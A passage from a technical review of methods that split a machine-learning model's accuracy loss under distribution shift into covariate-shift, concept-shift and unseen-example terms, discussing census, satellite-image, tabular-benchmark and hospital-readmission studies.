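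| Heckman and colleagues | 3 | One component, a difference between totals | Yes, within the overlap | Outcomes from both and an estimate of the common support |
| Ñopo | 4 | One component for each population | Yes, within the overlap | Outcomes from both and a matching rule |
| *OoD-Bench* | 2, which do not add up to a loss gap | Diversity shift | None | Labelled data from both and learned features, but no model's loss |
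| DISDE, Cai and colleagues | 3 | Unseen-example term if only the target has them, covariate-shift term if only the training data do | None, but the terms depend on S | Labelled data from both and a domain classifier |

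## Tests on census data where the cause of the shift is known

One way to test the method is to create a shift on purpose and check whether the decomposition attributes the loss to the correct term. Cai and colleagues did this three times with US census records from 2018, and the journal supplement adds a fourth experiment.

### Design and results

In every test, the model used entries such as age, marital status, citizenship and military service to predict whether a person had a job. Cai and colleagues turned several entries into yes-or-no columns. Schooling, for example, became three columns, one each for finishing high school, college and a postgraduate degree.

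Both the employment model and the domain classifier were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions about their records. In the employment model, each tree was limited to two questions in a row, so it sorted people into at most four groups. This makes the employment model very simple, which matters when judging the repairs. The domain classifier used the software's default settings, which don't limit the number of questions.

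The table gives the terms in percentage points of accuracy lost. The brackets show the range of standard errors from the ordinary bootstrap, the half-sample bootstrap and a formula based on the influence function. The last column gives the accuracy on the target before and after a repair.

| Planted shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Unseen examples | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
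| Education withheld, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 (0.66–0.96) | 6.29 (0.97–1.17) | 1.35 (0.68–0.86) | 61% to 70% |
| Training data only from people aged 25 or under | 0.23 (0.38–0.53) | −0.01 (0.43–0.56) | 17.21 (0.33–0.40) | 66% to 73% |
| People aged 25 or under over-represented | 2.03 (0.67–1.13) | 0.27 (0.97–1.26) | 5.15 (0.63–0.89) | 69% to 80% |

### Education withheld

For the move from West Virginia to Maryland, Cai and colleagues left education out of the inputs. Omitting a variable produces concept shift if the variable affects the outcome and its distribution differs between the two places. If e is a person's education and x is the rest of the record, then

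$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(y \mid x, e)\, p(e \mid x).$$

Even if people with the same x and e have the same chance of a job in both states, the left-hand side can change when p(e | x) does.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that in both states, among people with the same record, 60% of those with a degree and 40% of those without one have jobs. If 20% of this group have degrees in West Virginia, 44% of the group there are employed. A model without education as an input does best by predicting "not employed" for all of them, and it is wrong 44% of the time. If 60% have degrees in Maryland, 52% of the group there are employed, so the concept shift raises the error of the same prediction by eight percentage points, to 52%.

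A model given people's education would predict a job for graduates and no job for the others. It would be wrong 40% of the time in both states, so the concept shift would disappear. The error in Maryland would fall by 12 points, more than the eight-point concept-shift term, because education also improves the predictions in West Virginia. The repair in the real data could also reduce the error by more than the concept-shift term.

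The estimated concept-shift term is 6.29 points, about 75% of the total drop of 8.42, and it is more than five standard errors from zero. The other two terms are within two standard errors of zero. The method therefore identified the planted kind of shift, but the test can't show whether the term is the right size. West Virginia and Maryland are real states, and differences between their labour markets may also have contributed to the term. Repeating the split with education included would have shown how much of the term was due to education. Cai and colleagues instead report that the refitted model did well in both states. They give no new figure for West Virginia, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the states closed.

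### Training data without anyone over 25

In the next test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and the target was the general population. Here a little algebra gives the correct terms in advance. Let c be the share of the general population aged 25 or under, and suppose the training data are a random draw from that group. Then p(x) equals q(x)/c for everyone in the group and zero for everyone older. Putting this into the default formula for S gives

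$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q(x)}{1+c} & \text{if } x \text{ is aged 25 or under} \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Among the young, s and p are both constant multiples of q. S is therefore the same distribution as P, so the covariate-shift term must be zero. The concept-shift term must also be zero, because the young people in both samples come from one population and age is among the inputs. The whole gap should fall in the unseen-example term.

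The estimates were 0.23, −0.01 and 17.21, and the first two are within one standard error of zero. This result is the cleanest evidence in the four experiments, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the model or on anything unknown about the population. Serious oversmoothing by the domain classifier would have moved much of the 17.4-point gap into the concept-shift term, so the result also rules that out in this test.

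The result is only limited reassurance about the education test. Age alone separates the two samples here, but West Virginians and Marylanders may differ slightly in many columns at once, which is harder for a classifier to learn.

Someone who did not know the cause of the shift would next want to know which people were missing from the training data. Cai and colleagues looked at the domain classifier's feature importances, which measure how much each input helps the forest tell the two samples apart. Age correctly ranked first. However, feature importances do not show which differences raise the loss, because an input can separate two populations perfectly without affecting the model's errors.

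To repair the model, Cai and colleagues fitted a new one to more records from people of all ages. Accuracy on the general population rose seven points, from 66% to 73%, compared with an unseen-example term of about 17 points. The original model had been right about 83% of the time on young people. Older people's employment is probably harder to predict from these inputs, even with data on older people, so the new model could not have recovered all 17 points.

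### Training data with too many young people

The milder version of this test included people of all ages in the training data but over-represented those aged 25 or under. The concept-shift term should again be zero, and the estimate was 0.27. With a standard error of about one point, the estimate is consistent with zero but would not rule out a true value of two points.

The other two terms are harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues note that the covariate-shift term is larger than in the previous test, and they take this as a sign that reweighting might be enough, without new data. Reweighting did raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Yet the unseen-example term, at 5.15, was still two and a half times the covariate-shift term of 2.03. According to their own guide to the terms, a large unseen-example term suggests collecting new examples, so an analyst with only this split might well have paid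 for an unnecessary survey.

The definition of S explains why the unseen-example term is so large. Let m_P, m_S and m_Q be the shares of people aged 25 or under in the three distributions, and let r_young and r_older be the model's error rates in the two age groups. If the sampling favoured all young people equally, the two terms are

$$\text{covariate shift} = (m_P - m_S)(r_{\text{older}} - r_{\text{young}}), \qquad \text{unseen examples} = (m_S - m_Q)(r_{\text{older}} - r_{\text{young}}).$$

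Both terms contain the same difference in error, so the fraction of the gap in each term depends only on the age shares. The following table assumes that 30% of the target population is 25 or under.

| Share aged 25 or under in training | Share under S | Part of gap in covariate-shift term | Part of gap in unseen-example term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 54% | 46% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
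| 90% | 72% | 30% | 70% |
| 99% | 96% | 5% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the census test, 27% of the gap fell in the covariate-shift term and 69% in the unseen-example term. This is close to the row for 90%, so the estimates are what the method should produce if the training data were heavily skewed towards the young. Both terms have the same cause, and the split between them shifts gradually as older people become scarcer, which is an argument for reading them together. Whether reweighting can work depends on the number of older people in the training data, which the separate sizes of the terms don't show. The effective sample size after reweighting is a more direct guide.

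The strength of the evidence that the covariate-shift term differs from zero depends on how the standard error is calculated. The estimate of 2.03 is about three standard errors from zero using the half-sample bootstrap, but less than two using the influence-function formula.

### How far the repairs support the diagnoses

All three repairs raised accuracy, but the 80% achieved by reweighting is puzzling. Cai and colleagues obtained only 73% with new data from all ages, although both models were tested on the general population. With the same kind of model, reweighting should roughly match the accuracy of a model fitted to a real sample of the target population, not beat it by seven points. The 80% is also higher than the original model's accuracy on the easier mix of people it was trained on, which is about 76% when calculated from the three terms.

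Cai and colleagues do not explain the difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the standard errors of the terms are around one point or less. They may have added the new records to the old ones, which would have left the combined data skewed towards the young, or the two tests may have differed in some other setting. Until the cause is known, the comparison is not evidence that reweighting works better than collecting data.

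The simplicity of the employment model may also have made reweighting look unusually effective. When only the mix of inputs changes, the best prediction for each person stays the same. A flexible model with plenty of data can learn those predictions from a skewed sample, so reweighting changes little. But when a tree is limited to two questions, training it on a sample full of young people tends to select questions that distinguish among the young, and reweighting changes which questions are selected. The 11-point gain may therefore not carry over to the larger models people use in practice.

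A bigger gap in the evidence is that Cai and colleagues do not report trying any repair that the split indicated would help little. For example, they could have reweighted the West Virginia records to resemble Maryland's and checked that this gained little. Without such comparisons, we know that the chosen repairs helped, but not that the split led to better choices than a reasonable guess.

Cai and colleagues also chose the repairs knowing what had caused the shift. They ask the reader to imagine a modeller who doesn't know how the shift arose, but that modeller could learn from the split only that Y|X had changed. They knew education was the missing variable because they had removed it. A real analyst might consider dozens of candidates, some of which might not be available in any dataset. A blind trial, with one team planting shifts and another diagnosing them, would be a better test of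 practical value. Cai and colleagues published their code and data with the journal article, which makes such a trial easier to arrange.

The tests are also narrow. They all use the same prediction task and year of data, with only two planted causes, a missing variable and a skewed age distribution. None has a concept-shift term with a known, nonzero true size. None combines a planted concept shift with a planted change in the age mix, although real shifts often involve both. The results are evidence that the method can identify the dominant kind of shift in simple cases, but much weaker evidence that the individual figures are accurate.

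### Regret in two overlapping age groups

The fourth experiment is the one on regret, a model's loss beyond that of a model fitted to the population in question. Let f*_P be a model fitted to P and f*_Q a model fitted to Q. Cai and colleagues call these the oracles. The regret of the original model f at an input x is

$$R^*_P(x) = E_P[\ell(f(X),Y) - \ell(f^*_P(X),Y) \mid X=x],$$

and R*_Q(x) is the same with Q in place of P. Substituting these for R_P and R_Q in the three-term identity splits the change in regret instead of the change in loss.

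Squared loss shows what the subtraction removes. Suppose f(x) is a predicted probability of employment and η(x) is the true share of people with input x who have jobs. Then

$$E[(f(X)-Y)^2 \mid X=x] = \underbrace{(f(x)-\eta(x))^2}_{\text{avoidable}} + \underbrace{\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))}_{\text{unavoidable}}.$$

A perfect oracle predicts η(x), so its loss is the unavoidable part, and subtracting it leaves only the avoidable part.

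Suppose half of all 20-year-olds with a certain record have jobs and the model predicts 0.5 for them. Its loss is 0.25 and its regret is zero, because no model with the same inputs could do better. Now suppose 90% of 40-year-olds with a similar record have jobs, but the model predicts 0.7. Its loss is 0.13, of which 0.04 is regret. Moving from the younger group to the older one lowers the loss but raises the regret.

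The results were similar in the census data, where P was people aged 25 or under, Q was people aged 18 or over, and S was roughly those aged 18 to 25. The model's loss and regret both rose from P to S, but from S to Q its loss fell while its regret rose.

People aged 18 to 25 are harder to predict than children, but this only partly explains the model's higher loss on them. The model's regret also rose from P to S, which means it fell further behind the oracle for P.

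The separation is exact only if the oracles are perfect and the predictions are probabilities. The experiment used accuracy, which scores yes-or-no predictions. The best prediction at x is the more common outcome there. Regret is zero where f makes that prediction and |2η(x) − 1| where it makes the opposite one. An error in the predicted probability therefore adds regret only if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of one half.

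The oracles were also random forests, but their trees had a maximum depth of six, compared with two for f. Deeper trees make better oracles, but part of the regret then comes from f's simplicity and would remain even if f were refit to Q alone. A second comparison, with oracles limited to depth two, would measure how much refitting could gain without a more complex model.

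## Satellite images: how the choice of features changes the result

In the census tests, many people shared the same record, so it made sense to compare outcomes at the same X. This is not possible with photographs, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers and two images almost never agree on all of them. Cai and colleagues therefore let the analyst compare the two distributions using a summary of the data, Z, instead of X. They tried this on neural networks that classify satellite images, and the terms of the decomposition changed greatly with the choice of summary.

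### Replacing X with Z

Z can be any function of the inputs and the outcome. The conditional risk becomes the model's average loss among cases with the same value of Z,

$$R_P(z) = E_P[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid Z=z], \qquad R_Q(z) = E_Q[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid Z=z],$$

and the shared distribution S covers values of Z that both P and Q produce. The identity keeps its form:

$$\text{loss gap} = \underbrace{E_S[R_P(Z)] - E_P[R_P(Z)]}_{Z \text{ shift, } P \text{ to } S} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q(Z) - R_P(Z)]}_{(X,Y)\mid Z \text{ shift}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q(Z)] - E_S[R_Q(Z)]}_{Z \text{ shift, } S \text{ to } Q}.$$

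To estimate it, the analyst trains the domain classifier on Z and otherwise follows the same steps. The three terms can keep their names, but the concept-shift term now covers everything that differs between P and Q among cases with the same Z, including changes in any inputs that Z omits.

The simplest choice of Z is a subset of the variables. As Cai and colleagues describe their education test, Z is the census record without schooling. Z can also be metadata, meaning facts about a case that the model does not use, such as the country where a photograph was taken.

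A natural choice of features for a neural network is the output of its last layer before the prediction, a list of numbers written φ(X). The network's prediction depends on the image only through these features. With this choice, the concept-shift term measures a change in Y|φ(X), the distribution of outcomes among images that the network represents in the same way. Cai and colleagues suggest that a large term may mean the features are unsuitable for prediction across both datasets.

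When Z is the outcome Y, the method tests for label shift. For a classifier, R(y) is then the error rate within class y. The two outer terms measure the effect of changed class frequencies, and the middle term measures the change in error within classes. Using Y instead of X can reverse the result. In the earlier example where Y comes first and the model predicts x/2, the whole gap fell in the concept-shift term with Z = X. With Z = Y, the conditional risk is y²/4 + 1/4 under both P and Q, so the concept-shift term is zero and the whole gap comes from the changed distribution of Y.

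### Ordinary training and DANN on FMoW-WILDS

The satellite images come from FMoW-WILDS, part of the benchmark *WILDS* (2020), which collects datasets with naturally occurring shifts. The task is to classify each image as one of 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the target images from 2016 to 2018. The two sets show different locations and contain different proportions of images from the world's regions. For the decomposition, Cai and colleagues used 22,810 held-out images from the training period as the sample from P and 22,108 target images as the sample from Q.

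They did not train the networks themselves but downloaded them from the benchmark's leaderboard. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, had compared several training methods on these data. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the labelled training images. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) also uses target images without their labels. While the network learns to predict land use, an auxiliary classifier learns to guess from φ(X) which dataset an image came from. The training penalises features that make this guess easy, so in outline it minimises

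$$\text{training loss} + \lambda \times \text{distance between the distributions of } \phi(X) \text{ under } P \text{ and } Q,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the features look alike in both datasets, the hope is that a rule learned on the training images will also work on the target.

DANN did not improve accuracy here. In the region where each model did worst, Sagawa and colleagues measured a target accuracy of 34.8% for ERM and 34.6% for DANN, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.7 points across training runs. Two other methods that use unlabelled images scored higher. Noisy Student, which trains on an earlier model's predictions for those images, reached 37.8%, and SwAV, which uses them to learn features before the labelled training begins, reached 36.3%.

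DISDE cannot split worst-region accuracy, so Cai and colleagues split the drop in average accuracy instead. They used each network's own last-layer features as Z and a logistic regression as the domain classifier. The table gives the terms in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Term | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 2.82 (0.15) | 0.25 (0.13) |
| Concept shift | −0.04 (0.40) | 5.29 (0.40) |
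| Unseen examples | 4.62 (0.15) | 1.49 (0.13) |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

These figures are averages over three networks per method, trained with different random seeds. They come from the 2023 preprint because the supplement to the journal article describes the analysis of only one DANN network. DANN's slightly smaller total performance loss does not make it the better model, since its accuracy was already lower on images from the training distribution. Sagawa and colleagues report 57.9% for DANN on those images and 60.6% for ERM.

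The totals are nearly equal, but all of ERM's loss falls in the covariate-shift and unseen-example terms, while three-quarters of DANN's falls in the concept-shift term. As intended, DANN reduced the two terms for a changed mix of features, from 7.44 points to 1.74. The gain disappeared because the relation between features and land use differed between the datasets. Cai and colleagues conclude that requiring features to be indistinguishable between the datasets may have been inappropriate for these data, and they warn against methods that guard only against shifts in φ(X).

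The two columns also suggest different repairs for the same set of images. An analyst who saw only the ERM column would collect newer images, whereas one with only the DANN column might suspect that similar places now have different uses and look for a missing variable.

*WILDS* reports a worst-region accuracy of 48.6% for models trained on a mixture of old and labelled target images, compared with 32.3% for models trained on old images alone. The target images are therefore not simply too hard to classify. However, this improvement doesn't show whether the loss came from unfamiliar images or from a changed relation between images and labels, because training on labelled target images would repair the loss in either case.

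### How a representation can turn novelty into concept shift

A large concept-shift term for DANN does not require any change in what an image reveals about land use. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, explain why. Suppose Y|X is the same in both datasets. Among all inputs with the same features z, the distribution of outcomes in the target is

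$$q(y \mid z) = \frac{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} p(y \mid x)\,q(x)}{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} q(x)}.$$

This is an average of p(y | x) weighted by how common each input is in the target. The training version uses p(x) as the weights. If φ gives two different inputs the same features and their relative frequency changes, the average can change even if p(y | x) stays the same for both. The two averages agree for every P and Q only if φ is invertible, meaning that it gives different inputs different features.

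They illustrate the danger with points on a square centred at zero. The outcome is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Training points come only from the upper left and lower right quarters, and target points only from the other two. A model that uses only the horizontal position can learn to predict 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which is always right on the training distribution and always wrong on the target.

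If Z is both coordinates, P and Q share no inputs, so there is no S and the method can't be applied. If Z is the horizontal position, the two distributions are identical, so the terms for a changed mix are zero and the concept-shift term is 1. Yet the rule that links position to outcome never changed, and the model failed because every target point was new. A model that used the vertical position instead would also have identically distributed features and no training error, but it would be right on every target point, so these two criteria can't distinguish between the models.

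Partial merging has a milder effect. The following table uses the three age groups again and keeps the model's errors fixed, changing only which groups Z distinguishes. The overlap is again the sum of pq/(p+q).

| Groups that Z distinguishes | Overlap | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, middle, old | 0.293 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.169 |
| Young; middle and old together | 0.320 | 0.060 | 0.112 | 0.098 |
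| Middle; young and old together | 0.476 | 0.016 | 0.266 | −0.012 |
| None | 0.500 | 0 | 0.270 | 0 |

Merging groups never reduces the overlap between the two populations, so they look at least as similar under a coarser Z as under a finer one. When Z groups old people with the young, the populations look almost alike, and nearly the whole gap of 0.27 moves into the concept-shift term. Old people are still absent from the training data, but Z no longer distinguishes them from the young. ERM's column in the satellite study resembles the top row, and DANN's is closer to the third row.

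Johansson and colleagues include this effect in a bound on the target error. It has three parts: the training error reweighted to the target's features, a penalty for target features that are scarce in training, and a quantity η that they call the excess target information loss. In the notation used here,

$$\eta = E_Q[R_Q(Z) - R_P(Z)].$$

This is the concept-shift term averaged over Q instead of S. They describe η as unobservable because the methods they study have no target labels. DISDE uses target labels, so it can estimate the corresponding quantity over the features that both datasets share. This is an advantage when applying DISDE to DANN, because DANN's training reduces the observable distance between features but cannot detect a rise in η.

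Differences in class frequencies make such a rise hard to avoid. If φ(X) has the same distribution in both datasets, the network must predict any given class at the same rate in both. Suppose airports make up 10% of the training images and 20% of the target images. The network's error rates on the two datasets must then add up to at least 10 percentage points. The regional mix differs between the two periods in FMoW-WILDS, so the mix of land uses probably does too.

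Johansson and colleagues used handwritten digits to test the effect of unequal class frequencies. They trained DANN on labelled images of all ten digits and removed more and more digits from the unlabelled target data. Every digit left in the target had appeared in training, so ordinary training should have worked well, but DANN's target error rose steadily. They then kept DANN's features fixed and refitted only the final prediction step on target labels. The refitted model was almost as accurate as one trained entirely on target labels. DANN's features still separated the target digits, but the prediction rule learned from the training images no longer fitted them.

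The same experiment on the satellite networks would help explain the 5.29 points. If refitting the last layer on target labels restored most of DANN's accuracy, its features would still contain the information needed to classify the new images; otherwise, DANN would have discarded it. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Sagawa and colleagues report such a test, so hidden novelty is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of DANN's result.

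The choice of domain classifier may also explain the result. DANN's training removes differences that a classifier can find in φ(X), and a logistic regression detects only simple ones. The decomposition would count any differences the regression misses as concept shift, as with oversmoothing. Repeating the decomposition with a more flexible classifier, such as boosted trees, would show whether the 5.29 changes.

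Invariant features are not always harmful. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) sets out conditions under which different methods succeed or fail at learning the part of the data that stays the same across domains. Sagawa and colleagues found that DANN beat ERM when the shift was from photographs to sketches.

### Comparing two models through the same Z

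An attribution depends on the model, the two distributions and the chosen Z. The ERM and DANN columns differ in both the model and Z, so they measure different things. ERM's −0.04 is an average over images whose ERM features occur in both periods, while DANN's 5.29 is an average over a different and probably much broader set, the images whose DANN features occur in both. The comparison is good evidence that DANN made its own features more alike across the two periods without improving target accuracy. It does not establish that DANN made new errors on images whose ERM features occur in both periods.

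A common Z would answer that question. Both models would then have the same S and the same weights, and only their losses would differ. The analyst could even run the method once on the difference in loss for each image,

$$d(X,Y) = \ell(f_{\text{DANN}}(X),Y) - \ell(f_{\text{ERM}}(X),Y),$$

because every term is linear in the loss. The three terms for d would add up to −0.37 points, the difference between the two totals. Since both models classify the same images, errors that they have in common would cancel out, which should make the standard errors smaller.

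ERM's features could serve as the common Z. If DANN's concept-shift term came mainly from hidden novelty, most of it should move to the unseen-example term when measured in ERM's features. If it stayed large, DANN would be failing on images that resemble training images in ERM's features as well as in its own. But ERM's features are not invertible either, and they are tailored to ERM. Features from a third network, trained on other images, would be more neutral. Raw pixels would not work because the training and test distributions rarely overlap enough with so many variables.

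Metadata would give a common Z that people can interpret. The year and exact coordinates would not work, because no year occurs in both periods and the locations differ, but region can be used, because both periods include images from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the worst-performing region was generally Africa, which has the second-smallest number of training images. A split by region would measure how much of each model's drop came from the changed regional mix.

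But five regions are a coarse summary, and all changes within a region would count as concept shift. *OT on the Map* (2026), a study of geographic shifts, uses countries instead because images vary so much within a continent. It keeps only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images, to have enough data for each. An analyst who split the loss by region, by country and by a neural network's features could see which part of the attribution stays the same across all three.

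## What splits of this kind find in naturally shifted data

Cai and colleagues introduced the shifts in their census tests themselves, so they could check the split against a known answer. No such answer is available when a model moves to another state or hospital. Studies of natural shifts can still show which terms tend to be large, whether separate analyses of the same data agree, and whether repairs based on the split work.

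### Concept shift in five tabular datasets

In 2023, Liu, Wang, Namkoong and colleagues applied DISDE to tabular data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, the work that produced the WhyShift software. Three of their five datasets come from the American Community Survey and are used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has recently moved or has public health insurance. The other two concern the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides. The researchers arranged the data into 22 settings, each with one training population and one or more targets, and compared 22 training methods. For the decomposition, they used the best model from XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence.

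The researchers divided the concept-shift term by the total drop in accuracy to get concept shift's share of the loss. They added the covariate-shift and unseen-example terms and reported the sum as the effect of a change in X. The table shows the seven pairs they selected to illustrate different patterns.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy, points | Concept-shift share | R², training against target accuracy |
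|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, New York 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
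| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair artificially, drawing 80% of the training data from younger Californians and 80% of the target data from older ones. The concept-shift term should therefore be zero, and it was. Among the natural shifts, a change in X was prominent only in comparisons across time.

Six of the seven settings are natural, with 169 pairs of populations in total. Among the pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, concept shift made up over half of the drop in 87.2% of cases and over 60% of the drop in 70.2%. Both percentages would fit a group of 47 pairs, with counts of 41 and 33. Neither is a possible share of 169, although the main text reads as though all 169 pairs had passed the eight-point threshold. The paper's introduction puts the share of drops due mainly to concept shift at 80%. All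 these figures indicate that concept shift caused most of the large drops in this benchmark.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause the concept shift, as in the census test with education withheld. They expect less concept shift in images because a photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it. In the satellite study, the ordinary network's results fit this expectation, but the DANN network's do not.

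An R² near 1 in the table's last column means that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy on the target, which helps in choosing a model. *Accuracy on the Line* reported this pattern across many shifts. In the table, the pattern is fairly strong for the two pairs with little concept shift and weak for the other five. The relation between concept shift and R² is loose, though, since the taxi data have the largest concept-shift share but a higher R² than the accident data.

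### How the choice of comparisons affects the result

The 87.2% figure describes a particular collection of shifts. Most of the 169 pairs compare one of three training states with each of 50 targets, so a peculiarity of the Nebraska data, for example, could affect 50 pairs. The outcomes also use fixed cut-offs, which are likely to produce concept shift between places. The same job is more likely to pay $50,000 where wages are high, and a ride of the same distance takes longer where traffic is slow.

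Liu and colleagues also examined five widely used comparisons between demographic groups, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women. For each, they measured relative regret, which is how much the model's error on the target exceeds that of the best model for the target, divided by the best model's error. If the model is wrong 24% of the time and the best model 20%, the relative regret is 0.2. Relative regret was small in all five comparisons, which suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes is similar across these groups. A benchmark of demographic comparisons would therefore probably have found much less concept shift than a benchmark of comparisons between places.

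Adding the two X terms also hides the size of each one. A concept-shift share of 100% for the taxi data means that the two X terms add up to about zero. They could both be near zero, or a large positive term could cancel a large negative one.

### Repairs for the income model

Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose outcomes differed most between California and Puerto Rico. They fitted a separate model to the outcomes in each place, weighting both samples to resemble the shared distribution S, and then fitted a shallow decision tree to the absolute difference between the two models' predictions. The tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education.

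This finding led to two fixes. The first was to collect data where the difference was largest. The researchers added 250 Puerto Rican records to 20,000 Californian ones, drawing them either from everyone or only from the group the tree had found. The records from that group raised accuracy more across five kinds of model. The comparison is useful because both options required the same number of labels.

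For the second repair, Liu and colleagues added English proficiency as an input, because many of the affected jobs depend on communication and Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico. The XGBoost model's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.8% to 79.7%, while its accuracy in California stayed at about 81%. The same input produced no significant improvement in South Dakota. This contrast supports the idea that an added variable has to match the particular shift. The researchers chose English proficiency from what they knew about Puerto Rico; the tree did not identify it. They present the case as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

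Accuracy is also a weak test here. About 11% of the Puerto Ricans in the dataset earned over $50,000, compared with 41% of the Californians. Predicting a low income for every Puerto Rican would have been right 89% of the time, which is better than the repaired model. The gain could therefore come largely from predicting low incomes more often. Measuring accuracy separately within each income class, for example, would show how much the model had learned about who earns more.

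Changing the training method helped less. Methods that optimise for the worst case within a range of possible shifts did well in some settings and badly in others, and methods that rebalance groups performed about as well as plain XGBoost. Choosing hyperparameters on labelled target data substantially improved both the worst-case methods and the tree ensembles. A small labelled sample from the target can therefore help improve the model as well as decompose the loss.

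### Three analyses of Nebraska and Louisiana

Two later studies also used the insurance task, with models trained in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana, so readers can compare methods on nearly the same data.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* first divides the inputs into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and the remaining variables Z. It then switches three factors to their target versions in a fixed order:

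$$p(w) \;\rightarrow\; p(z \mid w) \;\rightarrow\; p(y \mid w, z).$$

The first two steps together give the effect of the changed mix of inputs, and the third gives concept shift, averaged over the target's inputs instead of over S. For the last two steps, the method also ranks the variables in Z. For concept shift, let Δ(x) be R_Q(x) − R_P(x), and let Δ_s(x) be the change in risk that would follow if Y|X had shifted only through a set of variables s. The value of that set is

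$$v(s) = 1 - \frac{E_Q[(\Delta_s(X) - \Delta(X))^2]}{E_Q[\Delta(X)^2]}.$$

A value of 1 means that the set of variables accounts for the change in risk at every input. Shapley averaging then turns the values of sets into scores for single variables. These scores are shares of variation across people, so they do not measure how many points of accuracy the model lost because of each variable.

A neural network's accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. Concept shift was the main cause, as in Liu and colleagues' analysis, and annual income contributed most to that shift. The paper suggests that differences in the cost of living may be the reason.

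Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, look for groups of people who are much worse off than the average. For concept shift, their method tests the hypothesis that every group A above a chosen minimum size satisfies

$$E_Q[R_Q(X) - R_P(X) \mid X \in A] \le \tau,$$

where τ is the largest drop the analyst is willing to ignore. A parallel test covers a changed mix of inputs. Searching for the worst group in a sample would exaggerate its loss, so the method uses one part of the data to find the group and another to test it.

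In the study's data, accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average. The test for concept shift found a group, about half of the Louisiana sample, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points. Covariate shift and concept shift each caused significant losses in at least one group. Of five categories of variables, demographics could explain the losses from both.

Both studies find that concept shift matters for this pair of states, but they point to different variables, partly because they define the candidate explanations differently. The 2024 method always includes sex, age and race in its hypothetical shifts and ranks only the other variables. Singh and colleagues put age, sex and race in a demographic category with marital status and citizenship, and put income in the employment category. Their method flags a category when it cannot be rejected as an explanation, which can happen because the explanation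 is good or because the sample is too small to reveal its faults.

The three studies' agreement on concept shift is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate datasets would be, because all three used the same survey. Singh and colleagues also chose this pair because Liu and colleagues had found a large drop there.

Singh and colleagues also tested a repair that used demographic variables to change the model's predictions only for the affected group, and compared it with retraining the model for everyone. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with public insurance than to one without it. The AUC was 69.2% for the original model, 73.0% after retraining (interval 71.0–75.0%) and 74.8% after the targeted update (72.8–76.8%). The study shows that updating helped, but the intervals for the two repairs overlap considerably,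 so it does not clearly show that targeting helped more.

### Two models of hospital readmission

Both studies also analysed health records, where a change in the mix of patients played a larger role. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* describes a model trained on general patients at a safety-net hospital to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on general patients and 53% on patients with heart failure, with 3,750 records from each population. The changed mix of patients accounted for most of the drop.

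Nearly every input had a different average in the two populations, so comparing averages did not help identify the cause of the gap. The ranking put two diagnoses at the top, one for conditions caused by drugs or toxins and the other for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients had reported current or past substance use. The paper suggests that closing the gap may require changes to hospital operations as well as to the model, but it does not test a fix for this case.

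Singh and colleagues studied a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but a group making up 41.8% of the target patients lost 15.4 points from a changed mix of inputs. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of shift. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After they corrected it, the changed mix no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

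As this case shows, any split based on recorded inputs can report a shift when only the recording differs. Suppose one hospital counts a patient's visits over one year and another over two. The same history then produces different records at the two hospitals, which changes the distribution of X. Y|X also changes, because the same record can now correspond to different histories. The decomposition would report both kinds of shift even if the two hospitals had the same patients and the same readmission rates. Checking how each column was produced takes less work than collecting data on new patients, and it should come first.

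Like *Why did the Model Fail?*, both methods assume that the target's support lies within the training support. The assumption is plausible for heart-failure patients, who would normally appear in a general hospital population, but less certain for a move between hospitals. When it fails, both papers suggest restricting the analysis to the common support. The results would then exclude the model's losses on patients outside that support.

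### Treatment effects in replicated experiments

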